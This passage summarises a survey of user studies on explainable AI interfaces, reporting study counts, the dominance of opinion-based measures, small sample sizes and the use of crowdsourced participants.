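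Only one of the 53 publications evaluated the interface by itself. The others tested whole systems, so the quality of the AI, the type of explanation and the screen design all affected the results. If Ms A is unhappy with the bank's page, she may dislike the layout, the model or the refusal.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* counts 121 user studies in the 100 articles it reviews. Nearly half of the interfaces it covers are static designs, which are adequate for testing a letter but can't show whether anyone would click a button.

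The survey sorted 126 measurements of explainability into six categories. Five categories, containing 113 of the measurements, covered people's opinions, such as how useful or accurate they found the explanation. The other 13 measurements were logs, mostly of clicks and time. Only two measurements concerned whether people could reproduce the system's reasoning, and the sample item for these is about whether people believe they could. The count may make the field look worse than it is, because it covers measures of the explanation itself and may leave out studies that recorded the accuracy of people's decisions.

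The studies had 95 participants on average, and 81 of the 121 had fewer than 100. Some were interviews, which don't need many participants. But an experiment that divides 95 people among four versions has about 24 in each group, barely enough to detect an effect size of 0.8. Of the 46 studies that the survey classes as purely quantitative experiments, 22 recruited people on crowdsourcing platforms, and one was a field experiment in which people used the system in their daily lives for four days.
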